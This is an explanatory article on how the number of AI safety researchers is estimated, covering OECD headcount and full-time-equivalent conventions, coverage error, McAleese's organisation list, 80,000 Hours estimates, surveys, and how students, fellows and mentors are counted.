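# Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and who is left uncounted

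## What does it mean to count AI safety researchers?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through faults in the systems, the way people use them, or the way companies and governments manage them. The people who do this work are in universities, charities, AI companies and government agencies, and have backgrounds in computer science, law, philosophy and many other subjects. Published estimates of their number range from about a thousand to several thousand. Much of the variation comes from decisions about whom to include, which researchers make before they collect any data.

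Technical AI safety is research on the systems themselves. A researcher might train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and then check whether it still refuses when someone words the request in an unfamiliar way. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, such as a study of which tests a company should have to run before it releases a model. Ethics-adjacent work deals with subjects such as fairness, bias and accountability. One example is an audit of whether a credit-scoring system illegally discriminates against applicants of one race. Only some definitions of AI safety include ethics-adjacent work.

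Several groups want a count of AI safety researchers. Charitable funders want to know how neglected the field is, since one more researcher probably adds more to a field of a thousand people than to a field of a hundred thousand. Governments and training programmes want to know where it is short of people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that workforce data influence which skills a country considers scarce, trains people in and tries to bring in from abroad. Researchers who study the field want to know its makeup by country, discipline and type of employer.

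### The four choices

Anyone who produces a total has made four choices, knowingly or not.

1. The subject that qualifies. A count may take in technical work only, or add governance, or add ethics-adjacent work as well.
2. The job that qualifies. An organisation that does AI safety research also employs programmers, managers, event organisers and accountants, and a count may include all of them or only the people who do the research.
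3. The unit. Headcount is the number of people who do any of the work, whatever share of their time it takes. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of labour equal to one person working full time, so two people at half time make one FTE.
4. The sampling frame, meaning the list or channel through which the counter actually finds people. It could be a list of organisations, the readership of an online forum or the author lists of published papers.

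In principle, a counter settles the first three before the fourth, deciding what to count and then looking for a way to find it. In practice, the order is often reversed. CSET describes studies of AI jobs in which the sorting rule defines the category, so an "AI job" is any job whose advertisement lists an AI skill. The same happens in AI safety if "researcher" comes to mean anyone who works at an organisation on the counter's list. Such a count can cover the listed organisations accurately and still provide little information about the field.

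### Coverage, in an invented city

Statisticians distinguish the people a count is meant to describe from the people it reaches. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames*, a set of quality guidelines for surveys, calls the first group the target population. Undercoverage is the part of that population missing from the frame, the list used for the count. Overcoverage is anything in the frame that should not be there, including duplicate entries.

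Suppose 40 people in a city do technical AI safety or AI governance research, and a foundation wants to know how many there are. Nobody has a list, so the foundation counts the names on the staff pages of five local charities that describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and gets 36.

Of those 36 entries, 26 are people in the target population. The other ten are overcoverage. Eight are staff who do other work, such as keeping the accounts or running events, and two are repeats, because two researchers each hold posts at two of the charities. The undercoverage is the 14 researchers who appear on none of the pages. Nine of them work in university departments, three at a software company and two in a government ministry.

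The total of 36 is close to the true figure of 40 only because ten wrong entries offset most of the 14 people the frame missed, who were 35% of those it was meant to find. Statistics Canada advises census-takers to publish the separate components of coverage error as well as the net figure, and here the net figure alone would hide most of the error. The list's make-up is more misleading than its size, because a reader would wrongly conclude that nobody in the city does AI safety research from a university post.

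Adding university staff lists would help much more than adding a sixth charity's staff page, which would probably cover the same sort of person already counted. Statistics Canada recommends combining lists in this way when no single one covers the target population, though the combined list must then be checked for duplicates.

### What the international standard says about jobs and units

For research in general, statisticians settled the second and third choices long ago. The standard is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to collecting figures on research and development (R&D) published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*, the manual is named after the Italian town where national experts first agreed on a common method in 1962. Its definitions are used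 well beyond the OECD's members, including in the United Nations indicator for researchers per million inhabitants, which UNESCO's *Goal 9* documents.

The manual sorts R&D staff into three functions and measures them in two units. The examples below apply its definitions to an imaginary AI safety project with three staff.

| Term | Definition in the manual | In the imaginary project |
|---|---|---|
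| Researcher | A professional who conceives or creates new knowledge, by doing research and by improving or developing concepts, theories, models, techniques, software and the like | Devises a new way to detect deception by a language model; works on it full time |
| Technician | A person whose main tasks need technical knowledge and experience, and who carries out scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision | Programs and runs the experiments to the researcher's design; half time |
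| Other supporting staff | Craft workers and administrative, secretarial or clerical staff who take part in R&D projects or have a direct association with them | Administers this project's budget; one day a week |
| Headcount | The number of individuals who contribute to R&D in a reference period, usually a calendar year | 3 |
| FTE | Hours actually spent on R&D in a period, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 |

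So the same project has one researcher, three staff or 1.7 FTE of labour, and all three figures are correct.

Whether someone counts as a researcher depends on what they do. The OECD warns against relying on job titles, degrees or seniority alone. This matters in AI, where a "research engineer" may lead a project or carry out another person's plan. Researchers and technicians both run experiments and write software, and the difference is mostly in who is responsible for directing the work. Managers who plan the scientific side of a project also count as researchers.

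Support staff count only if they directly serve the research. An accountant who works for a single research team counts, but staff in a large firm's general accounts department, who handle that team's budget along with everyone else's, do not. Security, cleaning and canteen staff are also excluded.

The manual asks for both a headcount and a count in full-time equivalents (FTE), because each misleads alone. Counting only people whose main job is research leaves out a professor who spends two days a week on it, while counting everyone who spends any time on it exaggerates the effort. If 20 of the 40 researchers in the invented city work on AI safety full time, 12 half time and eight one day a week, the headcount is 40 but the labour is 20 + 6 + 1.6 = 27.6 FTE, about 31% lower, even with no disagreement about who belongs in the count.

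A few conventions keep the two figures consistent:

- No one can contribute more than one FTE in a year, however many posts they hold.
- People who spend less than 0.1 FTE on research, about 20 working days a year, should normally appear in neither total.
- A headcount should preferably refer to a fixed date. A total of everyone who worked at some point in the year is more prone to double counting.

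Even a headcount on a fixed date can include a person twice if two employers report them, and the OECD says such a total is better read as a number of jobs.

The manual treats FTE as the main figure for international comparison and recommends headcounts mostly for describing who the staff are. That division suits the uses of an AI safety count fairly well. A funder who asks how neglected the field is wants to know how much labour goes into it, so FTE is the better unit. Headcounts are better for showing which countries or disciplines are represented.

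For business research, the OECD recommends surveying every firm that is known or very likely to do R&D, then sampling all the other firms to find those doing R&D that nobody knew about. An organisation list, which adds up the estimated safety staff of each organisation on it, takes only the first step. Without a sample of other organisations, there is no way to tell from the list how much is missing.

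### A field with no code and no register

The Frascati definitions help distinguish a researcher from a technician, but they don't help decide whether a paper about biased credit scores is AI safety. Other fields can often use an official category to decide what belongs, but AI safety has no occupational code of its own, no professional register and no agreed definition.

If AI safety researchers had their own occupational code, a census or labour survey could be used to count them. The international classification that the manual refers to places most researchers in a very broad group, "Professionals", whatever they study. Some national classifications are changing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* is under revision for 2028, and China plans to add AI agent developers as a specialty within an existing occupation, according to Xinhua's *China set to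 unveil 12 new occupations* (2026). But a new code for people who build AI would not by itself identify those who study its safety.

A register of AI safety researchers would provide a sampling frame, which is a list from which to count or survey them. Statistics Canada draws its farm surveys from a Farm Register, and a medical regulator can say how many doctors hold a licence. Nobody needs a licence to do AI safety research, and people can enter or leave the field without telling anyone.

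The lack of a definition is the most basic problem, since a code or a register would need one too. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research trends, found no authoritative journal for AI safety, no single category for it in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research. ETO had to write its own deliberately broad definition, centred on whether AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects, and it tells readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates.

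### How a larger count fixed its definition first

Counting the people who build AI is a related problem with much richer data. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), written for CSET, counts these workers in the United States. It defines an AI development job as one that requires specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems.

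They then wrote a rule for doubtful cases. A role that clearly contributes to development counts, whatever skills it requires. A role that might contribute counts only if it clearly requires technical AI skills, and a role that does not contribute never counts. The rule is a little looser than the definition, which requires both skills and contribution, so a project manager on a development team can qualify through contribution alone. Both the rule and the definition are published, so readers can judge whether the mismatch matters.

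Experts then applied the definition by hand to 1,023 job advertisements and marked 230 of them as AI development. The team used these examples to develop labelling rules and train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They ran it on about 485 million US advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, and it classified 1.6 million as AI development. CSET's previous method, which counted entire occupations, gives 80 million for the same advertisements.

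To get from advertisements to workers, Rathinam and Kinoshita took each occupation's share of qualifying advertisements, multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation, and added up the results:

workers = Σ (share of advertisements that qualify × people employed), summed over occupations

This came to about 519,000 people in March 2026. CSET's old definition gives nearly 28 million, or roughly one American worker in six. The calculation assumes that the mix of jobs on offer matches the mix of jobs people hold. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The 519,000 figure could therefore be quite inaccurate, but the assumption seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifty to one.

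Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. Broad counts of the "AI workforce" combine people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in some other job, and people whose tasks AI may change. A government that took 28 million as its supply of builders would see no shortage. It might also offer the wrong help, since a course in training neural networks is of little use to an office worker whose tasks are being automated. Occupation codes mix these groups because they count everyone with a given job title. Only 52% of advertisements for data scientists met the new definition, compared with 94% for machine learning engineers. CSET points out that codes can also miss people who develop AI under a job title that sounds unrelated. Lists of skills can count a job as AI work because of one passing mention of AI.

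A definition that requires only "work on AI safety" covers both people who build safety tools and people who use them. It would include someone who devises a test for dangerous capabilities and someone who enters the test results on a compliance form as a small part of a different job.

The method would be hard to apply to a field as small as AI safety. If a classifier wrongly marked one in every 200 of the 519,000 American AI developers as a safety researcher, it would add about 2,600 people to the count, more than twice the roughly 1,100 FTE that one 2025 estimate gives for AI safety worldwide. A hand-made list of organisations avoids most of that overcounting but misses people who work anywhere else.

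## How have AI safety researchers been counted, and what do those counts leave out?

Most counts of AI safety researchers are lists of organisations. The most cited count, in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives a total of roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE). McAleese posted the analysis in September 2025 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many people in the field read. No fuller count seems to have replaced it. Qureshi (2026) still relied on it in February 2026 in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

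### What is in McAleese's list

McAleese looked for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that runs web searches and writes a report, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also shared data. To estimate staff numbers, McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output, and then made "an intuitive guess", as it is described in the post's comments. For big AI companies, McAleese started with their research agendas and papers and counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability (the study of how a model works inside). For policy institutes that cover many subjects, McAleese guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

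The first version of McAleese's count had 620 technical full-time equivalents (FTE) at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical FTE (governance, policy and advocacy) at 45. A reader then noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced these with a single row of 30 and made some other changes. The current version has 604 technical FTE at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTE at 49. The total in both versions rounds to 1,100.

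Six organisations account for 35% of the technical total: the UK AI Security Institute (50 FTE), Anthropic (40), the model-testing organisation METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). More than half of the rows have five FTE or fewer, so a wrong guess about Anthropic's figure could distort the total more than leaving out several start-ups.

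The numbers themselves look like guesses. Of the 111 active rows in the two published tables, 59 end in 0 or 5, where exact counts would produce about 22. Readers with some knowledge of particular organisations also disputed three of the rows:

- Ben Plaut, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), put its technical staff at 18 FTE. The list has 10.
- A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on the governance of very advanced AI.
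- Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, against 30 in the list.

If all three corrections are right, they add 18 FTE and remove about 19, so the total barely changes, even though the three rows, which total 65 FTE, are off by a combined 37. The other rows may well be more accurate, because people mostly comment on numbers that look wrong to them. The Leverhulme correction also depends on a narrower definition of the subject than the list uses.

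McAleese's previous count, from 2022, had a lower and an upper bound for every row, which added up to a range of 140 to 761 around a central figure of 363. The 2025 tables have only one number per row. If the newer guesses are as uncertain as the older ones, the 2025 total of 1,100 implies a range of about 425 to 2,300. That range is probably too wide, because it assumes that every guess errs in the same direction. But it only allows for mistakes about organisations on the list, and any that McAleese never found would add to the total.

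### How fast is the field growing?

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year, and 24% a year for the number of organisations. The published totals suggest faster growth. McAleese's estimates of technical staff rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26% a year. Over the same period, the estimates for the whole field rose from 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year.

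The curve is flatter largely because McAleese's model uses each organisation's current staff figure, the only one on the list, for every year since the organisation was founded. McAleese gave this explanation when a reader on LessWrong said that the number for 2015 looked too high, and agreed that it was. The model therefore has 30 safety FTE at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded, out of 50 worldwide. Growth from 50 to 604 FTE over 15 years is 18% a year. With one FTE at DeepMind in 2010 instead of 30, it would be 25%.

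Under this rule no organisation ever grows, so the curve rises only when somebody founds a new one. A company that doubled its safety team between 2023 and 2025 adds nothing to the slope. The rule also helps to explain why the curve levels off at the end, which made one reader wonder whether growth was slowing. McAleese replied that the year was not over and that more organisations would appear, which is part of the answer. But organisations that began in 2025 have also had less time to hire, and they contribute only 24 FTE to the list, compared with 136 for those that began in 2023.

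In the 2022 analysis, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size. The table shows that the choice of assumption greatly affects estimates of recent growth. The first and last rows apply the two assumptions to the same 2025 list. The third row uses the 197 FTE at named organisations in McAleese's 2022 count, excluding that count's row for everyone else.

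| Basis for technical FTE | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, with every organisation always at its present size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| McAleese's rounded totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Named organisations in the 2022 count, then the 2025 list | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| 2025 list, with every organisation growing steadily from one person | 158 | 604 | 56% |

The 16% is too low, for the reasons above. The 56% is probably too high, because some organisations hire quickly and then stay the same size. For example, the straight-line rule gives the start-up Conjecture one person in 2022, but McAleese's 2022 count gave it ten. The 45% is also too high, because some of the staff counted as new work at places McAleese had not listed before. Stanford's Center for AI Safety and the groups of Sharon Li and Dawn Song together have 35 FTE in the 2025 list. None of the three was in the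 2022 list, although the 2025 list dates them all to 2020 or earlier.

These numbers seem to support no estimate more precise than growth of 25% to 45% a year. In a passage about MATS in *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) puts growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% a year but does not explain the calculation. One reader of McAleese's post compared the 21% with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year in research that makes AI more capable, and suggested that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but the 21% is poor evidence for it because it comes from a curve that ignores hiring at existing organisations.

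McAleese's 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the new one gives more than 100. Another reader argued that if each new count finds people who had been in the field for years, today's count is probably missing people too, and the true number could be 50–100% higher.

The 2016 figure gives the argument little support. For the organisations on the 2025 list, the constant-staff rule gives 108 FTE in 2016, while the older straight-line rule gives about 34. Nearly all of the upward revision therefore comes from the change of rule rather than from newly discovered people. In reply, McAleese mentioned both causes but did not say how much each contributed.

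The growth figures for non-technical work are even less reliable. McAleese fitted a straight line and described it as growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The published totals, 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025, imply growth of 71% a year. Much of that growth reflects a broader list. The 2022 figure was meant to cover research, while the 2025 table also includes campaign groups such as PauseAI (20 FTE) and 50 FTE at the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees its AI law. The 40% growth rate for the whole field has the same problem.

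### People at safety organisations, or people who work on safety?

In a comment on McAleese's post, Plaut also argued that the total is really the number of people who work at AI safety organisations, while plenty of safety research comes from places that don't describe themselves that way. Plaut could vouch for this in technical research at universities and expected it to be true elsewhere. The list also includes some employees of safety organisations who do other work, but Plaut thought the undercount was larger.

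McAleese agreed and called the total a proxy for the size of the field. McAleese gave the example of someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary performance tests and new alignment methods, which are ways to make a model behave as its developers intend. That person does safety research but isn't counted, even as half an FTE. Plaut replied that the total also misses some researchers who work more or less entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to an organisation that does.

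Plaut asked for the rules on what counts as AI safety and named two kinds of group that the search had missed: Chinese institutes and American programmes on "responsible AI". The rules matter because a web search for AI safety organisations mostly finds organisations that use that term.

McAleese's 2022 count suggests that Plaut is right about the direction of the error. Its "Other" row contained 80 of the 277 technical researchers. To fill that row, McAleese went through everyone who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, and picked out those who did not work at a listed organisation. They included independent researchers, trainees and graduate students. The listed organisations therefore accounted for only 71% of the technical researchers McAleese counted.

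The 2025 list has no such row. It names only two researchers, with one FTE each, though McAleese said that an "other" category might follow. If the 2022 share still held, the technical total would be about 850 instead of 604. Some people in the old row would now appear under MATS or another programme, so the real gap may be smaller. But the old row covered only people who posted on the Alignment Forum. A professor who published safety research in computer science journals and never posted there was in neither part of the count.

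Sixteen of the active technical rows in the 2025 list are university groups or individual professors, with about 130 FTE, or 22% of the total. Most of these rows are named after one professor, which suggests that a group gets listed if somebody has already connected its leader with AI safety. A department where six people each supervise one student on a safety problem is unlikely to appear, because it has no team page to find.

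The list also omits some organisations that do use the label. One reader thought dozens were missing and gave examples that McAleese had not come across. Kidd mentions about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, while McAleese's two lists include about 110 different organisations. But the median organisation in the technical table has five FTE, so forty more of that size would add only 200 people, far too few to turn 1,100 into several thousand. If the true number is that high, most of the missing people must work somewhere that nobody would list as an AI safety organisation, or at a large employer whose safety staff McAleese underestimated.

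The method that CSET used for AI developers doesn't depend on a list of employers, but its errors could swamp a field this small.

### Earlier estimates, and the origin of "a few thousand"

The first estimates were rough. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 50 in 2020. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated 100 by assuming ten groups with about ten researchers each. Todd later said the number was off the top of his head and left out the most recent year of growth.

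80,000 Hours' own estimate for 2022 was higher. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the number of people working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI that year at about 300, based on data from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. The original 90% range ran from 100 to 1,500, but people who repeated the estimate often gave only the 300.

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate to 400 FTE, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. It said that the change reflected a better method and no notable growth in the field. The new figure combined three sets of estimates:

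| Method | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of organisations in AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| An adapted estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic work | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 organisation list, slightly reclassified | 267 | 81 |

80,000 Hours took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. This gives a single high estimate less influence than an ordinary average would:

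technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance and strategy = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is about 419, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 400. It separately estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, though that estimate is extremely uncertain.

The only method that tried to include academic research in general produced more than twice as many technical researchers as either organisation list. Its 90% range was very wide (125 to 1,848), so the estimate is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Plaut's complaint. 80,000 Hours took a geometric mean, which moved the result back towards the lists that academics were most likely to be missing from.

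McAleese's 2022 count also came to about 400, after rounding 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers up to 300 and 100. But the 80,000 Hours figure combined three estimates, one of which was McAleese's and another of which was also a tally of staff at known organisations. Two counts that cover the same organisations will miss the same people, so close agreement between them doesn't show that either is complete.

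More recently, 80,000 Hours has suggested that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. It starts from McAleese's figure of 1,100, which it says might be an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi repeats the estimate and the reason for it. Neither article gives a calculation for getting from 1,100 to a few thousand, so the higher number is a judgement about how many people McAleese's list missed, rather than a second count.

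The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand could still be right. The 2022 estimate that included academia had about 2.5 times as many technical researchers as the two lists. If that ratio held in 2025, McAleese's 604 would become about 1,500, and adding 500 non-technical FTEs would bring the total to around 2,000. 80,000 Hours refers to people, which suggests a headcount, while McAleese counted FTEs. The 80,000 Hours figure also covers all major risks from AI, including some unrelated to power-seeking systems, the subject of the article. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that the field tripled in a few months.

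### Whom a survey reaches

Surveys can collect information that staff pages don't show, such as how much of their week people spend on safety. But there is no register of AI safety researchers, so organisers distribute surveys through the channels they have: a link on a forum, an email to a mailing list, a message to the alumni of a fellowship, or snowball referral, in which each respondent passes the survey on to others.

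Each recruitment channel reaches different people. A forum link reaches people who visited while the post was near the top of the page. A mailing list reaches people who signed up for something at some point. Fellowship alumni are easy to contact and tend to be early in their careers, since most fellowships are for people entering the field. Snowball referral can reach people these channels miss, but only if someone already in the sample knows them. If the researchers at two universities have never worked together, a survey that starts at one may never reach the other.

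If 16 of the 40 researchers in the previous section's invented city read a local AI safety forum, a survey linked there might get eight replies. Organisers who know that half of the relevant readers responded can work back from eight to 16, but they can't learn about the other 24 researchers from the replies. Even if reminders and prizes raised the response rate among those readers to 100%, the survey would still miss 60% of the city's researchers.

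LessWrong and the effective altruism movement, whose supporters try to work out how to do the most good, survey their own readers and members. The results can reveal a lot about those communities, but less about researchers outside them. In 2022, McAleese quoted a figure of about 450 out of 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety in 2021, more than most estimates at the time gave for the whole world. The difference probably arose partly because the lists missed many people and partly because respondents used a looser definition of working on AI safety than the list-makers did. A survey in which people classify themselves can't separate these two effects.

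*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how much the choice of recruitment channel can affect who is counted. To find out why AI experts disagree about the danger of an AI catastrophe, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had either worked in machine learning or published a peer-reviewed paper. Most were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 people on LinkedIn, and safety researchers who had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was based. In total, 111 people replied, or about 10%.

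Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the answers to a question about current work. That is at most ten people and probably eight, since the published percentages fit a total of 86 answers but not 111. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship, so the 9.3% depends heavily on how many fellows Field emailed and how willing they were to reply. Multiplying it by the number of AI experts in the world would not give a valid count of safety researchers, and Field doesn't do this.

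Respondents also had to choose a single description of their work, and the options included academic researcher, industry engineer or researcher, and AI safety researcher or professional. A university researcher who studies how to stop language models from giving dangerous advice could reasonably have picked the academic option. Some safety researchers may therefore be among the 66.3% who called themselves academics, and the survey provides no way to identify them.

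Recruitment affects what safety researchers appear to believe as well as how many there appear to be. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), Field found that safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the groups, but about eight safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, can't show what safety researchers in general believe. Someone who works on the reliability of medical AI might answer much more like the academics, and is much less likely to have been a fellow.

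Academics who don't use the forums are probably the largest group that surveys miss, for the same reason that organisation lists miss them. They learn about new work from conferences and journals, so they don't see survey links on LessWrong. The Field survey was better at reaching them because it invited NeurIPS authors regardless of whether they belonged to any community. However, most of the replies come from people who work on something else. A survey of that kind would need a very large sample, or a separate search for papers on safety, to include enough safety researchers to analyse. Researchers who have difficulty reading English face a further barrier.

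People who avoid the label are harder to reach, since they may stop at the first question even if they receive a survey. Someone who studies how to make a model reliable might see "AI safety" as the name of a movement concerned with human extinction, and decide that the survey is for other people. When a label becomes popular, counts can instead overstate growth. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, who described their subject as "AI governance" in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. This growth of almost 90% a year is far faster than most estimates for the field. Some of the 300 are surely new to governance research, but others may have been doing it for years and only recently added the words to their profile.

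Surveys can miss employees of AI companies and governments for a different reason. These people may be on the right mailing lists and have no doubt that their work is AI safety, but an employer can tell its staff not to answer outside questionnaires, or make them cautious about describing unpublished work. The survey organiser can't distinguish them from people who were too busy or uninterested to reply. The usual remedy is to give more weight to replies from similar people, but this works only if the employees who stayed silent resemble those who answered, and if nobody at a company answered, there are no replies to weight.

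## How should part-time researchers, students and fellows be counted?

An imaginary university lab has a professor who spends 20% of the working year on AI safety and four doctoral students who each spend half their time on it. Two fellows come for three months and work only on safety, and an engineer works on it full time all year.

| Member of the lab | Time on safety | Months present | FTE over the year |
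|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 20% | 12 | 0.2 |
| Four doctoral students | 50% each | 12 | 2.0 |
| Two fellows | 100% each | 3 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 100% | 12 | 1.0 |
| **Total: 8 people** | | | **3.7** |

The lab has a headcount of 8 and supplies 3.7 FTE of labour. Someone who counts only full-time staff gets 1.

The count also depends on the date. If both fellows come in the summer, the lab has eight people on 1 July and six on 31 December. It has 5.2 FTE while the fellows are there and 3.2 for the rest of the year, an average of 3.7 over the whole year.

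### Professors and doctoral students

The professor's 20% is the hardest number in the table to find out. The OECD points statisticians to time-use surveys, in which academics report how they spend their hours, but a general survey of that kind measures total research time and not the share spent on safety. The share of a professor's papers that deal with safety is a rough substitute, though it can mislead if students did most of the work on those papers.

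The error hardly matters for one lab, where a true share of 10% would lower the total from 3.7 to 3.6 FTE, but it could matter a lot across a field. A thousand professors at 20% supply 200 FTE, and at 10% they supply 100, while the headcount stays at 1,000. At 5% they supply 50 FTE, but each falls below the OECD's cut-off of 0.1 FTE, so its rules exclude all thousand from both the headcount and the FTE total.

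Doctoral students make up half of the lab's people and 54% of its labour, so leaving them out cuts the lab's count from 3.7 FTE to 1.7. The OECD treats doctoral students who do research as researchers, but whether they belong in a university's total depends on their funding and on whose research they do. Students the university pays to do research count as its own personnel. Those who do research for it with outside funding or none count as external contributors. Students who do only independent research don't count at all, even if they have a grant. Master's students count only if they are paid for research or if their research time is substantial and separable from their coursework.

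These rules help match a university's research staff to its research spending. They work less well for counting the people in a field, because a student who chooses a safety topic independently adds as much to the field as one who works on a professor's grant. It seems better to include every doctoral student who does safety research, counted by the share of their time they spend on it.

### Fellows, and the date of the count

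Many people now enter AI safety through short fellowships. MATS, the training programme that shared data for McAleese's count, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its largest cohort so far, according to the *Summer 2026* page on its website. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, so each supplies about a fifth of a year's labour, and the 120 fellows together supply 23 to 28 FTE.

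The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is bigger but much less intensive. It pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects, done remotely and part time, typically for 5 to 20 hours a week. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 of the 6,000 applicants in its latest round.

MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. If each had 120 fellows, the two programmes would compare as follows.

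| Way of counting | MATS, three cohorts of 120 | SPAR, one round of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass through in a year | 360 | 500 |
| People present on a day during the programme | 120 | 500 |
| People present on a day between rounds | 0 | 0 |
| FTE over the year | about 78 | 16 to 63 |

A headcount on a fixed date can produce a misleading zero. The MATS autumn cohort finished on 4 December 2026 and the next one starts on 19 January 2027, so a count of people in the main programme would be zero on 31 December, a date a statistician might well choose, but 120 in July.

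People who pass through a programme and people who are there at any one time are linked by a simple formula:

average number present = people who pass through in a year × average stay in years

For MATS this gives 360 × 0.218, or about 78, which equals the FTE figure because the fellows work full time. The formula is useful when a programme publishes only its cohort sizes and dates.

Counting only the main cohorts still leaves out fellows who stay on. MATS offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months and has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. If half of a 120-person cohort took six-month extensions, they would supply 30 FTE, slightly more than the whole cohort would during the summer programme.

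For SPAR, the OECD's cut-off of 0.1 FTE affects the count more than the date does. Someone who does one three-month project a year must work about 12 to 16 hours a week on it to reach the cut-off, depending on how the person counting treats holidays. Participants who work five or ten hours a week would appear in neither total unless they did other safety research that year. The same round might therefore add 500 people to a count with no minimum, but far fewer to one that follows the OECD standard.

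Programme growth can also be mistaken for growth in the field. MATS had 31 fellows in its first full-scale cohort, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, and growth from 31 to 120 over four years is about 40% a year. SPAR had 309 participants in autumn 2025, according to Kairos, so a round of more than 500 about a year later is an increase of over 60%. A headcount of everyone who had taken part would rise as these programmes grew, even if nobody created any permanent research jobs.

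How much that matters depends on how many people stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kairos, which runs SPAR, could identify only about 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after any of its programmes. The comparison is unfair to SPAR, because Kairos calls its number conservative and used a strict test of which organisations qualify, and many SPAR participants may still be studying. Even so, a SPAR participant is probably much less likely than a MATS fellow to be in the field a year later. People who stay can be counted twice in an annual total, for example as a fellow until August and as a company employee from October.

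A count of researchers should leave out the participants in some programmes. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, includes ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches engineers the skills for alignment research. ARENA participants are taking a course, while MATS fellows carry out research projects, so it makes sense to count only the fellows, though both might say that they are "on an AI safety programme".

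### Mentors, independents and people with two affiliations

Most of the 100 mentors in the MATS summer cohort already have research jobs, so counting them as 100 additional researchers would overstate the size of the field. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. For 120 fellows over 12 weeks, that minimum comes to 1,440 hours, or 0.7 FTE across all 100 mentors. Three hours a week would come to about 2 FTE. If a count already includes a mentor's employer, the mentoring adds nothing to it, because those hours are part of a working week already counted.

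Lists of mentors are still useful for finding people. SPAR had mentors from Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT in spring 2026, and some of them probably work in departments that no list of AI safety organisations includes. Whoever does the count should check the mentors' names against the existing list of researchers and add only the new ones.

Without that matching, the same person can appear on several lists. SPAR invites graduate students to apply as mentors, and some of its mentors come from MATS. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists two affiliations for Chen, its lead author, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program, along with a New York University email address. Chen could therefore be on three separate lists. The OECD's limit of one FTE per person helps only if somebody notices that the three entries are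 the same researcher.

Under OECD rules, an organisation that lends staff to another should leave them out of its own research personnel. The same rule would work for fellows. If MATS places someone with a team at the UK AI Security Institute, either MATS or the institute should count that person, but not both, and the published method should make clear which.

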